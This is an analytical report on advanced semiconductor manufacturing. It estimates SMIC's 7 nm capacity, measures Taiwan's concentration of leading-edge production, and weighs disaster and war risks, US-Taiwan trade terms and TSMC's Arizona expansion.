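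SMIC's revenue gives a rough check on the 2026 forecast. TSMC earns an estimated $8,300–9,200 for a 7 nm-class wafer. At the lower price, sales of 60,000 wafers a month would have brought SMIC about $1.5 billion in the third quarter, half of its wafer revenue. Phones, computers and tablets together accounted for only 32.6% of wafer revenue, or about $1.0 billion. Even if all of that came from 7 nm-class wafers, SMIC would have sold no more than 40,000 a month at that price.

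This calculation has two weaknesses. SMIC does not report data-centre revenue separately, so some AI chips may be counted under consumer or industrial products. Its price for 7 nm wafers is also unknown, though it is unlikely to be much lower than TSMC's, because SMIC's process needs more steps and its customers have few alternatives. A higher price would reduce the estimated number of wafers.

Slower expansion and the delay between installing machines and finishing wafers probably explain part of the gap. The rest is unexplained because neither Nikkei nor SemiAnalysis publishes the data behind its figure. A range of 20,000–60,000 wafers a month is a safer estimate for SMIC at the end of 2026 than any single number, and the revenue check suggests the lower half is more likely. Hua Hong would add a few thousand if it met its plan.

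### Expansion targets and their limits

China would have to add 10,000 wafers of monthly capacity every quarter to go from 20,000 to 100,000 wafers a month in two years. In the third quarter of 2026, SMIC's total capacity, including older processes, grew by the equivalent of about 9,000 12-inch wafers a month. China would need to add advanced capacity alone slightly faster than that to meet the two-year goal, and more than twice as fast to meet the one-year goal. Hua Hong and the Huawei-linked plants could contribute, but they have little or no record of volume production at 7 nm.

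One of Nikkei's sources also described a goal of adding another 500,000 wafers of capacity by 2030, which is better read as a political ambition than a forecast. The increase would be about as large as SMIC's present capacity for all chips, and larger than TSMC's estimated leading-edge capacity in Taiwan at the end of 2026.

The companies do not lack demand. *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) reports that Zhao Haijun, SMIC's other co-chief executive, said the industry expects a severe shortage of capacity in 2027, lasting until at least the middle of 2028. Central and local governments already help decide which chip designers get advanced capacity, and Nikkei Asia reports that Huawei gets the most.

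Equipment, especially lithography machines, is the main limit. Patel and colleagues report that SMIC stockpiled foreign tools before new export restrictions took effect, and that one ASML DUV model capable of 7 nm-class production could still reach some SMIC plants in 2025. But an executive at a foreign equipment maker that supplies SMIC told Nikkei that the restrictions would make a very fast expansion difficult.

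Chinese machines could loosen this limit, but the evidence is still thin. DIGITIMES's *Shanghai rises as China's lithography hub* (2026) mentions reports that a domestic immersion DUV machine has entered mass production. Even if it has, the machine must also align repeated exposures accurately enough for 7 nm. In November, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, China's leading lithography company, displayed a model of a new "dry" machine. Dry machines have no water between lens and wafer and print coarser patterns than immersion machines, so this one would be useful mainly for a chip's less demanding layers.

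SMIC also has to choose between making denser chips and making more chips. Its next process, N+4, should increase density by about 20%, but Epoch AI expects further progress with DUV to require more complex patterning and reduce throughput.

Expansion costs SMIC money even when its fabs are full. Depreciation and amortisation made up about 42% of its cost of sales in the third quarter. New lines add to these charges before they produce many chips, though state support makes it easier for SMIC to tolerate low profits.

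### Is the gap with TSMC closing?

Xiang Ligang, who heads a technology institute in Beijing, told the state-run Global Times that China's gap with the international frontier is "no longer wide", citing simultaneous progress in chip design, equipment, packaging and materials. Mark Li, an analyst at the investment research firm Bernstein, was more cautious. He told Nikkei that Chinese equipment makers had made meaningful progress except in lithography, and that logic production had room to grow.

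There is evidence for the optimistic view. SMIC, which lacks EUV, matched the density of a TSMC process that uses it, and a second Chinese company is now trying to make 7 nm chips. If China came anywhere near its target of 100,000 wafers a month, its advanced output would grow by a much larger percentage than TSMC's.

Epoch AI argues that China will remain behind through 2030. It expects TSMC's best process to stay about twice as dense as SMIC's, because both companies are improving. It expects the gap in finished AI chips to widen. Nvidia's best chip has about 7 times the rated computing power of Huawei's in 2026, and Epoch AI expects that ratio to reach about 17.5 in 2027. Nvidia gains from both denser processes and larger packages.

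The timing of each generation also suggests that SMIC is falling further behind TSMC. TSMC began volume production of 7 nm chips in 2018, and SMIC shipped its first about four years later. TSMC's N6 followed in late 2020, and SMIC's equivalent reached phones five years later, in late 2025. TSMC has made 5 nm chips in volume since 2020, and more than six years later SMIC still has no process of comparable density in mass production.

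China can therefore narrow the gap in the number of advanced wafers it makes even as its manufacturing technology falls further behind. The extra wafers would matter most to Chinese chip designers that can no longer use TSMC, but Nikkei's sources doubt that even a drastic increase would meet all of China's demand.

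## How to measure the concentration of production

Estimates of Taiwan's share of the world's advanced chip capacity range from about 45% to 92%, depending on the year, the node threshold and which fabs an analyst counts. Each estimate can be correct for what it measures, but people often quote these figures without saying what they measure.

### Where the 92% figure comes from

The most repeated figure is Taiwan's 92% share of the world's capacity for logic chips under 10 nm. It comes from *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Value Chain* (2021), a study by Boston Consulting Group and the US Semiconductor Industry Association. The study used SEMI's fab data for 2019 and attributed the other 8% to South Korea. Such chips accounted for only 2% of the world's wafer capacity at the time, and almost all of them were 7 nm, because TSMC didn't make 5 nm chips in volume until 2020.

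BCG's summary, *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain*, gives the split in the present tense, so people can easily repeat a 2019 number years later as if it were new.

*Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Varadarajan, Koch-Weser and colleagues, 2024), an update from the same two organisations three years later, put Taiwan at 69% and South Korea at 31% for 2022, again for logic under 10 nm. The figures cover commercial fabs that use 8-inch or larger wafers and can start more than 5,000 a month. TSMC was expanding throughout, but Samsung started from a much smaller base, so the fall in Taiwan's share from 92% doesn't mean that Taiwan made fewer advanced chips.

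The 2022 figures show no share for the United States, partly because of how process nodes are named. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwanese research firm says TSMC will maintain foundry lead* suggests that Intel 7 counted as a 10 nm process and so just missed the cutoff. Samsung's 8 nm process would meet the cutoff, although it is an extension of Samsung's 10 nm generation and much less dense than Intel 7. The 69% figure therefore leaves out a large amount of comparable production in the United States and Israel.

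### How the threshold and the choice of fabs change the result

Evertiq's *Taiwan's foundry capacity share projected to decline to 41%* reports TrendForce's estimates that in 2023 Taiwan had 46% of all foundry capacity, 68% of capacity at 16/14 nm and finer, and nearly 80% at 7 nm and finer, which TrendForce calls the EUV generation. In this one set of data, Taiwan's share rises as the threshold gets finer because other countries' fabs drop out of the count.

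The OECD's data show a much smaller lead. They cover logic under 20 nm, which in practice is close to TrendForce's 16/14 nm line, and give capacity in 8-inch equivalents. Dividing by 2.25 converts that to the 12-inch wafers these fabs use. The OECD doesn't state a world total, but it counts 48 such fabs with an average capacity of 72,000 wafers a month, for a total of about 3.46 million.

| Location | 8-inch equivalents a month | 12-inch wafers a month | Approximate share |
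|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 1,550,000 | 689,000 | 45% |
| United States | 840,000 | 373,000 | 24% |
| China | 390,000 | 173,000 | 11% |
| All others | 680,000 | 300,000 | 20% |

The unit doesn't affect the shares, as long as every country's figure uses the same one. Taiwan looks less dominant here mainly because a 20 nm threshold includes the 16, 14, 12 and 10 nm generations. TSMC's and Intel's leading-edge fabs in Arizona can start at most about 70,000 wafers a month between them, so most of the American total must come from older processes. In China, even the higher estimates of 7 nm-class capacity account for only about a third of the 173,000. Some of the rest belongs to TSMC, which makes 16 nm chips in Nanjing.

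The choice of which fabs to count matters as much as the threshold. TrendForce counts foundry capacity, while the OECD also counts fabs that serve only their owners. Intel's large in-house capacity probably explains most of the difference between the US share in the TrendForce data (12%) and in the OECD data (24%). The foundry figure is more useful to a customer looking to replace TSMC.

Another reason the OECD's figure for Taiwan is low is that its data predate TSMC's 2 nm production. Like any wafer count, the figure also gives a 14 nm wafer the same weight as a 3 nm wafer, which sells for several times as much.

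| What the share measures | Year | Taiwan | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All wafer capacity | 2019 | 20% | BCG and SIA |
| All logic capacity | 2019 | 40% | BCG and SIA |
| Logic under 10 nm | 2019 | 92% | BCG and SIA |
| Logic under 10 nm | 2022 | 69% | Varadarajan and colleagues |
| Foundry capacity, 16/14 nm and finer | 2023 | 68% | TrendForce, in Evertiq |
| Foundry capacity, 7 nm and finer | 2023 | Nearly 80% | TrendForce, in Evertiq |
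| Logic under 20 nm, all owners | 2025 | About 45% | Calculated from OECD data |

All of these shares are based on where the factories are, not who owns them. Location is the better measure for risks that strike a place, such as an earthquake or a blockade. Ownership matters more for who sets prices, chooses customers and has the knowledge to run the process. In each of the five economies with the most capacity, domestic companies own most of it, so the choice of measure makes little difference to their totals. It makes a large difference for leading-edge chips in Arizona, where TSMC would own more than a third of the capacity even if Intel's Fab 52 were running at full capacity.

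### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

A single country's share ignores how the rest of the market is divided. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) takes every producer into account by adding up the squares of their percentage shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and four equal producers score 4 × 25² = 2,500. Squaring each producer's percentage share gives the largest producers most of the weight. The 2023 US merger guidelines classify a market as highly concentrated above 1,800.

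The index for 3 nm-class and finer capacity at the end of 2026 has to be calculated from estimates for individual plants. TSMC can start about 180,000 wafers a month at 3 nm and 90,000 at 2 nm, all in Taiwan. The calculation uses the 40,000 that Intel's Fab 52 could start once full and the forecast of 21,000 for Samsung at 2 nm. It leaves out Intel's Oregon site and any remaining Samsung 3 nm lines because neither company publishes capacity figures for them. It also excludes Rapidus's pilot line and Intel's Irish fab, whose processes fall between TSMC's 5 nm and 3 nm.

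| Company | Country | Wafers a month | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | Taiwan | 270,000 | 81.6% | 6,654 |
| Intel | United States | 40,000 | 12.1% | 146 |
| Samsung | South Korea | 21,000 | 6.3% | 40 |
| Total | | 331,000 | 100% | 6,840 |

The index is 6,840 by both company and country, because on these assumptions each company makes its finest chips in only one country. This level of concentration is about the same as in a market with one and a half equal-sized producers.

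Uncertainty about the smaller producers affects the company index but not the conclusion that production is highly concentrated. If Fab 52 is only half full, the index rises to about 7,600. If the missing plants double both Intel's and Samsung's capacity, it falls to about 5,300, which is still almost three times the antitrust threshold.

The indexes by company and by country will move in opposite directions when TSMC starts making 3 nm chips in Arizona. If it adds 25,000 wafers a month there and nothing else changes, the index by country would fall to about 6,100, because Taiwan's share would shrink, while the index by company would rise to about 7,000, because TSMC's share would grow. New TSMC fabs outside Taiwan can therefore make supply less vulnerable to a disaster there while making customers more dependent on the company.

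Revenue gives a lower figure, an index of about 5,350 based on TrendForce's ranking for the second quarter of 2026. TSMC had 72.5% of foundry revenue, a record according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). The full table, published by Evertiq, gives Samsung 5.9%, SMIC 5.4%, UMC 3.9%, GlobalFoundries 3.2%, Hua Hong 2.3% and four smaller companies 0.8% each.

This index covers foundry sales at every process generation, including older ones where TSMC has many competitors. TSMC still dominates because its newest wafers are expensive. The four Taiwanese companies in the top ten took 78% of foundry revenue, but fabs in Taiwan had only 46% of foundry capacity in 2023.

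The ranking omits Intel, although its foundry division has about twice the revenue of Samsung's. Nearly all of Intel's foundry revenue comes from its own product divisions. A revenue ranking of foundries is a good guide to competition for outside orders, but it doesn't reliably show which companies can make advanced chips.

### What earthquakes have done to output

Taiwan and Japan are prone to earthquakes, which have tested the fabs there several times. On July 28, 2026, an earthquake of about magnitude 7 forced TSMC to shut its fab in Kumamoto. A day later, DIGITIMES reported that power and other utilities were working normally, staff were inspecting and recalibrating equipment, and builders had returned to the construction site of the second fab. The fab was fully back to normal within a week, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Kumamoto fab back to normal after earthquake* (2026). An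 analyst quoted in Focus Taiwan's *Japan quake seen having limited impact on TSMC Q3 revenue* (2026) expected little financial effect. The shutdown did not reduce leading-edge output, because the fab makes only older kinds of chip.

Earthquakes in Taiwan are a better test for the leading edge. After a strong earthquake in April 2024, TSMC had more than 70% of its tools running again within ten hours and estimated its loss at about NT$3 billion. Another near its Tainan fabs in January 2025 cost it about NT$5.3 billion after insurance. Each loss was less than 1% of a quarter's revenue.

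The worst interruption on record came in September 1999, when an earthquake in central Taiwan cut electricity to the Hsinchu Science Park and shut it down for six days. Memory-chip prices tripled, according to BCG and SIA. They also report that a one-hour power cut at a single Taiwanese memory fab in December 2020 affected 10% of the world's DRAM supply.

Modern leading-edge fabs have recovered quickly from strong earthquakes, but production has become more concentrated since 1999. TSMC's Fab 18 in Tainan probably has about half of the world's capacity for chips at 3 nm and finer. A disaster that destroyed the machines there, rather than knocking them out of alignment, would be unprecedented. TSMC's other sites are in different cities, which limits the damage any one earthquake could do. A blockade of Taiwan would affect all the sites there at once, because the island imports nearly all of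 its fuel and the fabs import their machines and many of their chemicals.

### Why other fabs cannot take over quickly

If TSMC's fabs in Taiwan stopped, Intel and Samsung could replace less than a quarter of the 270,000 wafers a month lost at 3 nm-class and finer processes. They could supply about 61,000 a month, but only by dropping all their own and their customers' current orders. There would also be little spare capacity at 5 nm and 4 nm, where TSMC's lines were fully booked in the second quarter of 2026.

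Free capacity at another foundry would not be enough to move a chip's production there. The OECD concludes that process technologies are not interchangeable even at the same node. Chip designers use a foundry's own standard cells and follow its rules for the width and spacing of wires. A layout drawn for TSMC's 3 nm process breaks Samsung's rules, so the designer has to redo the physical layout, order new masks, run test chips and check that the product is reliable. On TSMC's January 2026 earnings call, Wei said customers take two to three years to prepare and design a product for a new advanced process. Even a much faster emergency effort would probably take more than a year.

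TSMC's own fab in Arizona is the main exception, because it runs a 4 nm process that TSMC's customers already use. But the fab is small, customers already buy its output, and the AI chips it makes have depended on packaging in Taiwan.

TrendForce found that some chip designers were spreading orders over several foundries and asking each foundry to validate production lines in more than one region. This makes it easier to move production later, but designers pay for the extra engineering, and duplicate orders can make demand look larger than it is.

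BCG and SIA estimated in 2021 that the rest of the world would need at least three years and $350 billion to replace Taiwan's foundries, which then earned $42 billion a year. TSMC alone earned $122.4 billion in 2025, so replacing the foundries would probably cost much more today.

### What a blockade or war would cost

BCG and SIA also considered a one-year halt to all Taiwanese foundry production. The foundries would lose $42 billion in revenue, and makers of electronic devices would lose $490 billion, about 12 times as much, because a missing chip can hold up a whole phone, car or server.

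Estimated losses from a war are far larger. In February 2026, Bloomberg Economics modelled five possible futures for the Taiwan Strait, ranging from war to reconciliation. In the worst, a war between the United States and China would cost $10.6 trillion in the first year, or 9.6% of world GDP (reprinted in Insurance Journal, 2026). Asia Business Daily's *If War Breaks Out, Korea's Economy Could Shrink 23%* puts the losses at 40% of GDP in Taiwan, 23% in South Korea, 11% in China and 6.6% in the United States.

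These totals include much more than chips. *Xi, Biden and $10 Trillion Cost of War* (2024) describes an earlier version of the model, which assumed that the United States could rally its allies to restrict trade with China. In that version, a year-long blockade would cost 5% of world GDP and a war more than twice as much. Without the allied restrictions, the modelled cost would presumably be lower. Even if BCG and SIA's $490 billion were tripled to reflect TSMC's growth, it would be about a seventh of the $10.6 trillion. The comparison is rough, since one figure is lost sales and the other is lost GDP, but it suggests that the general collapse of trade accounts for much of the cost of war.

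Later figures from the same research unit also differ. Leonard (2026), in *The EU has a US$2 trillion Taiwan problem*, reports a global loss of "more than 8 percent". Germany would lose about 14%, roughly twice as much as the United States or China. That implies a loss of around 7% for China, compared with 11% in the February figures. The estimates are useful as orders of magnitude, so differences of one or two percentage points between them mean little.

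The shortage would also be uneven. Leonard describes an exercise in which European officials considered what would happen if Taiwan's chip exports fell by half. The Europeans thought their economies could cope. Delegates representing Taipei and Washington then told them that the United States would get all the remaining chips, because Taiwan depends on it for military support. How the remaining chips are allocated could therefore matter more to a buyer than the total loss of output.

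### The "silicon shield"

Many people think the concentration benefits Taiwan. The journalist Craig Addison popularized the term "silicon shield" in a 2001 book arguing that the chip industry protects the island. China would hurt its own economy by disrupting the fabs, and the United States depends on them too heavily to let China take or destroy them. The cost estimates fit this reasoning. *Xi, Biden and the $10 Trillion Cost of War Over Taiwan*, the 2024 Bloomberg analysis reprinted in The Columbian, concludes that such a high cost gives all sides a strong incentive to avoid a crisis.

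The argument depends on China's leaders weighing Taiwan mainly in economic terms. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* disputes this, noting that Beijing wanted unification long before advanced AI and would want it without any economic gain. Chinese regulators are also considering barring companies such as Huawei and Alibaba from using overseas foundries, including TSMC. If China stops buying Taiwan's advanced chips, it will have less to lose if the fabs shut down. The proposed ban also weakens the opposite fear, that China would invade to capture the fabs.

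In *The Chain of Peace*, Pham and Scholten (2026) think the shield is real but that most people misunderstand how it works. If TSMC could make its chips entirely from Taiwanese inputs, they argue, its fabs would be worth seizing, as oil fields were for Japan in the Second World War. But the fabs need EUV machines from the Netherlands, photoresist from Japan and design software from the United States, so an invader could capture them but couldn't run them for long. ASML's EUV machines alone contain about 100,000 parts from more than 5,000 suppliers, according to BCG and SIA.

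This is a convincing reason to think conquest wouldn't give China a working TSMC, but a weaker reason to expect peace. A government that wants the island for political reasons may accept the loss of the fabs, and a blockade doesn't require anyone to operate them. Pham and Scholten cite the political scientist Dale Copeland, who argues that trade discourages war only while leaders expect it to continue. US export controls have already cut China off from TSMC's best AI chips, so on Copeland's theory they have made the fabs less of a deterrent to war.

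Recent events don't show deterrence rising with concentration. TSMC's revenue share reached a record in the same quarter that Jennifer Welch, chief geoeconomics analyst at Bloomberg Economics, said deterrence "may be at its weakest point in years". She said this when US weapons stocks were depleted and President Trump's willingness to support Taiwan was in doubt. Leonard found no sign that China planned to invade soon. Any deterrent effect of the chip industry is hard to separate from the effects of military strength and American politics.

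American dependence has grown in the meantime. Nvidia's Vera Rubin AI platform relies on 150 supply-chain partners in Taiwan, and the Council on Foreign Relations doubts that new American plants will reduce this dependence soon enough to affect AI competition with China. The Council wants Washington to cite the dependence when arguing for stability, both at home and in Beijing. In *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, Goldstein (2026) warns that the shield could trap the United States. A country that can't do without the fabs has a reason to fight for them even when it would otherwise stay out.

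Taiwan's government has its own reason to limit how much production moves abroad. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026) reports that after TSMC announced another $100 billion for Arizona, the cabinet said it would work to keep the company's most advanced technology at home. If American dependence on its chips protects Taiwan, every leading-edge fab in Arizona reduces that protection a little. The new fabs matter less on Pham and Scholten's account, because a captured fab in Tainan would still need Dutch machines and Japanese chemicals.

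## How to judge forecasts that production will spread

In 2023, the research firm TrendForce forecast that Taiwan's share of advanced foundry capacity would fall from 80% to 66% by 2026. The share has fallen, but probably only to between 70% and 80%. Several foreign plants ran late while TSMC kept expanding in Taiwan, and newer forecasts could go wrong in the same way.

### Testing the 2023 forecast

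TrendForce's forecast, reported by the Taipei Times, covered chips at 7 nm and finer. It put the United States' share of this capacity at 12% in 2026 and China's at 1%.

No published figure for 2026 uses the same threshold as the forecast. TrendForce's *Foundry Capacity Market Share of Advanced Process to Decline in Taiwan, Korea* (2024) puts Taiwan's share at 66%, but for 2024 and for all processes at 16/14 nm and finer. Taiwan's share by that broader definition was already 68% in 2023, so the 66% figure doesn't show that the forecast came true early.

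According to estimates for individual plants, TSMC's Taiwanese fabs can start about 510,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and finer. Its first Arizona fab, Samsung's 2 nm lines, SMIC's advanced lines and Intel's Fab 52 (once full) together add about 126,000. This excludes Samsung's older advanced lines, because the company doesn't publish their capacity. The 2023 split gives a rough idea of their size. If TSMC had about 300,000 wafers a month in Taiwan that year, the other 20% of the world's capacity was about 75,000, most of it Samsung's.

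Adding those 75,000 wafers gives Taiwan a share of about 72% at the end of 2026, or 76% excluding Intel, which makes few wafers for outside customers. The US share is about 9% with Intel and under 4% without it. China's share is probably 3–8%, well above the forecast.

Delays at new plants partly explain why the forecast was wrong. TSMC had aimed to start production at its second Arizona fab in 2026, and Samsung had planned to open its Texas fab in 2024. Meanwhile, TSMC tripled its 3 nm capacity, partly by converting 5 nm lines, and started 2 nm production in Taiwan.

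### What forecasters expect now

TrendForce has also pushed back its forecast for the United States. In May 2024 it expected the country to have 22% of advanced capacity in 2027. Ten months later, its *U.S. to Hold Over 20% of Advanced Semiconductor Capacity by 2030* (2025) gave the same share for 2030 instead. TSMC had just promised three more Arizona fabs, but TrendForce expected them to begin mass production only after 2030.

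TrendForce forecast that the U.S. share of advanced-node capacity would reach 28% by 2030, according to SemiMedia's *Global chip capacity shifts as U.S. advanced node share seen reaching 28%* (2025). A month later the firm's figure was 24%, according to *Taiwan at the Core* (Tung, 2026), a book by Taiwan's representative in Singapore. Tung also reproduces an estimate by the Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI), a Taiwanese research body.

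| Forecast | What it counts | Year | Taiwan | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrendForce, December 2025 | Advanced processes | 2030 | 55% | 28% |
| TrendForce, January 2026 | Advanced processes | 2030 | 56% | 24% |
| ITRI, October 2025 | 6 nm and finer | 2029 | 61% | 16% |
| OECD data, if companies build everything planned | Logic under 20 nm | No date | About 40% | About 29% |

TrendForce's figures are hard to compare even with each other, probably because the firm changed what it counts. SemiMedia (2025) cites a TrendForce estimate that the United States had 11% of advanced capacity in 2021, but the January 2026 series starts at 18% for the same year.

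The January series also covers much more than the leading edge. It assigns 11% of US advanced capacity in 2030 to GlobalFoundries, which makes nothing finer than 12 nm. It assigns 38% to Intel, 34% to Samsung and only 16% to TSMC, so most of the forecast capacity depends on Intel and Samsung, whose plants in Ohio and Texas have already had long delays.

ITRI assumes that companies will build what they have announced, on schedule, so it forecasts that Rapidus will have 16% of the world's 2 nm capacity in 2029 and TSMC 53%. If TSMC reaches its reported target of about 260,000 wafers a month by the end of 2028, Rapidus, which had a pilot line in 2026, would need nearly 80,000 a month to have that share.

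The OECD lists planned additions of 620,000 wafers a month in the United States and 470,000 in Taiwan, in 8-inch equivalents (about 276,000 and 209,000 12-inch wafers). If companies complete all the planned fabs worldwide, the US share would rise from 24% to about 29%. But if they complete only half of the US additions and all of those elsewhere, it would stay at 24%.

### The US-Taiwan agreement

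On January 15, 2026, the United States and Taiwan made a trade deal that rewards Taiwanese chipmakers for building American fabs. The law firm Thompson Hine noted that the governments did not release the full text at the time. The main terms come from a U.S. Department of Commerce fact sheet, *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership*.

According to the fact sheet, Taiwanese companies will invest at least $250 billion in American chip, energy and AI production, and Taiwan will provide at least another $250 billion in credit guarantees. In return, the United States limits its general "reciprocal" tariff on Taiwanese goods to 15%, down from 20%. Tung describes both sums as "up to" $250 billion, so the two sides disagree on whether the figure is a minimum or a maximum.

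Much of the investment was already planned. Taiwan's deputy premier, Cheng Li-chiun, said the $250 billion figure was based on companies' existing plans, according to The Decoder's *Taiwan agrees to $250 billion US chip investment as Washington cuts tariffs*. TrendForce's *Taiwan-U.S. Trade Deal Cuts Tariffs from 20% to 15%* (2026) counts $100 billion that TSMC had pledged in 2025. The Commerce Department also credits the deal for the $100 billion that TSMC added in July 2026. If both sums count, TSMC accounts for $200 billion.

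The import allowances apply to any future chip duties under Section 232, a US law that allows tariffs on national security grounds. While a Taiwanese company builds a US fab, it may import 2.5 times the fab's planned capacity without paying these duties. After completion, the allowance falls to 1.5 times the new capacity. A company building a fab planned for 25,000 wafers a month could therefore import 62,500 wafers a month without these duties during construction, and 37,500 afterwards. This gives a company that wants to keep the larger allowance a reason to start another fab.

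Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said companies that don't build in the United States could face tariffs of up to 100%. He wants to move about 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain and production capacity there. Bernstein's Mark Li calculated that TSMC could export all its Taiwanese output duty-free once 40% of its capacity was in the United States. The duty-free allowance is 1.5 times US capacity, so it would then cover the 60% of TSMC's capacity that remained in Taiwan.

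That calculation applies only if all of TSMC's Taiwanese output goes to the United States. If half of it did, TSMC would need only 25% of its capacity in the United States to avoid the duties. The allowances alone may therefore not lead TSMC to build as much there as Lutnick wants.

### TSMC's $265 billion commitment

TSMC's planned US investment has grown from $12 billion in 2020 to $40 billion, then $65 billion, $165 billion and, since July 2026, $265 billion. President Trump put the total at $365 billion when TSMC broke ground on its fifth Phoenix fab on December 4, 2026. Stimson (2026), in *Chip giant TSMC announces surprise $100B US investment*, reports that Wei announced another $100 billion at the ceremony. But TSMC confirmed the total was still $265 billion, according to *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Phoenix Fab as Trump Inflates Investment Figure* (Focal News, 2026). Wei may have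 been referring to the July increase, which includes the fifth fab. $265 billion is the figure to use until TSMC publishes a higher one.

TSMC's $265 billion U.S. commitment has no public spending schedule, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion U.S. Chip Expansion* (2026). It equals more than four years of TSMC's entire capital budget at the 2026 rate. If a third of that budget went to the United States each year, spending the full amount would take about 13 years.

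### How to discount an announcement

A plant's status is the first thing to check because it limits how soon the plant can produce chips. Wei estimates that a fab takes three to five years from the start of construction to mass production, so the fifth Phoenix fab should reach that stage between late 2029 and late 2031. A fab without a construction date should carry little weight in a forecast for 2030.

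Installed equipment is stronger evidence than a finished building. A company can leave a building empty while it looks for customers, but it has less reason to buy billions of dollars' worth of machines without orders. TSMC has installed equipment in its second Arizona fab but not in its third, so it makes sense to include the second in a forecast for 2028.

The next check is to compare the fab's process with the newest one in Taiwan on the day it opens.

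| Arizona fab | Process | Start in Arizona | Start of that process generation in Taiwan | Newest in Taiwan when the Arizona fab opens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 4 nm (5 nm class) | Late 2024 | 2020 | 3 nm |
| Phase 2 | 3 nm | Third quarter of 2027 | Late 2022 | 2 nm and A16 |
| Phase 3 | 2 nm or A16 | Around 2030 | Late 2025 for 2 nm | A14 or newer |

Each process reaches Arizona about four to five years after Taiwan. If a company announces a "2 nm" fab while 2 nm is the world's best process, the fab may no longer be at the frontier when it opens.

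Finally, compare the new capacity with growth elsewhere:

new share = old share × (growth of US capacity ÷ growth of total capacity)

Growth rates alone can be misleading. The market research firm IDC expects foundry capacity of all kinds to grow by 8.4% a year in the United States from 2025 to 2029 and by 2.8% in Taiwan, SemiMedia reports. But Taiwan had 44% of the total in 2024 and the United States had 6%, so at those rates Taiwan would still add more than twice as much capacity as the United States.

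The same arithmetic applies to TSMC's leading-edge fabs. The example below assumes that each Arizona fab can start 25,000 wafers a month.

| Scenario | Taiwan, wafers a month | Arizona, wafers a month | Arizona's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | 370,000 | 25,000 | 6% |
| Three Arizona fabs, Taiwan doubles | 740,000 | 75,000 | 9% |
| Ten Arizona fabs, Taiwan doubles | 740,000 | 250,000 | 25% |
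| Ten Arizona fabs, Taiwan stops growing | 370,000 | 250,000 | 40% |

In the second row, Arizona's capacity triples but its share rises by only three percentage points. The ten fabs match the Arizona Commerce Authority's count of TSMC's plans. Even those ten would reach Lutnick's 40% only if TSMC stopped expanding in Taiwan, where its building programme includes 13 fabs.

### Taiwan's rule on the newest processes

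Taiwan's government reviews large overseas investments by its chipmakers and limits which processes they can take abroad. The limit used to be "N-1", or one generation behind the newest process in Taiwan. In late 2025, officials described a stricter "N-2" rule, which requires a gap of two generations.

How strict the N-2 rule is depends on what counts as a generation. When TSMC starts making 3 nm chips in Arizona in 2027, its newest processes in Taiwan will be 2 nm and A16. The Arizona chips will be two generations behind, and so comply with the rule, only if A16 counts as a generation of its own. TSMC describes A16 more like a version of 2 nm, which would put 3 nm only one generation behind. In June 2026, Tung described the gap as "roughly one to two technology generations", which suggests that Taiwan does not apply a strict two-generation limit.

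The rule therefore delays the transfer of new processes but doesn't limit how much TSMC can build abroad. It also casts doubt on Trump's claim, reported in EconoTimes' *Trump Says TSMC’s Planned Arizona Investment Will Reach $365 Billion* (2026), that the fifth Phoenix fab would be the first to make 1.4 nm chips. TSMC plans to make them in Taiwan from 2028, before that fab is likely to open, so the Phoenix fab could at most be the first in the United States.

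### Cost and delay in the United States

TSMC expects its overseas fabs to reduce its gross margin by 3–4 percentage points, which would cost it $5–7 billion a year at its expected 2026 revenue. Customers pay more too. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said in 2025 that chips from Arizona cost 5–20% more than the same chips from Taiwan. Buyers of expensive AI processors may readily accept that premium in exchange for a second source of supply.

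Part of the extra cost comes from distance. Tung writes that most Taiwanese chemical and materials suppliers are moving only part of their operations to Arizona. TrendForce cites a Taiwanese newspaper's argument that ramping up 2 nm production requires constant coordination between departments and suppliers, which is easier when everyone is nearby.

Schedules for new US fabs have a mixed record. TSMC's first Arizona fab began production in 2024, as originally planned, although TSMC had warned in 2023 that a shortage of skilled workers would delay it until 2025. The second fell two years behind schedule, but TSMC then made up one of those years. Samsung's Texas fab is about two years late, and Intel's Ohio site, first planned to open in 2025, is at least five years late. Readers who have only a company's first date for a new US site should allow at least one or two extra years.

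### The case for a faster move

There are good reasons to think relocation will go faster than it did after 2023. TrendForce, citing the City of Phoenix, reports that yields at TSMC's first Arizona fab now match those in Taiwan. Whether they would was one of the biggest doubts about the project. TSMC has also built a local workforce and now has strong demand from American AI companies.

The financial incentives are also stronger. Besides the tariff threat, the United States offers a tax credit for new chip plants, which a 2025 law raised from 25% of their cost to 35%. Companies must start construction by the end of 2026 to qualify. TSMC broke ground on its fifth fab less than four weeks before that deadline, so the timing may reflect the tax credit more than when TSMC needs the capacity.

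The City of Phoenix expects Arizona to have about 30% of TSMC's capacity at 2 nm and finer once the announced projects are complete. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, says this equals only about 10% of TSMC's current global capacity, and that the share could shrink as the company keeps investing elsewhere.

Taiwanese forecasts are lower. The economics ministry expected the United States to have 15% of TSMC's advanced capacity in 2030 and 20% in 2036. Lien Hsien-ming, who heads a Taiwanese economic research institute, expects less than 15% of TSMC's most advanced production to be there by 2029, according to bne IntelliNews' *Limited shift of TSMC’s advanced chips to US expected* (2026). Both forecasts were made in January 2026, before TSMC added $100 billion, so they may be somewhat low. Taiwan's government also has a political reason to reassure voters that the industry is staying,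 just as Phoenix has a reason to promote its site.

The July funding is unlikely to spread production much before 2030, because fabs that broke ground in late 2026 will barely have started operating by then. The first signs of a faster spread would appear at the third Arizona fab. If TSMC installs equipment there by 2028 and begins 2 nm production before 2030, the ministry's forecast of 15% will look too cautious.

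## How to turn wafer counts into AI chip counts

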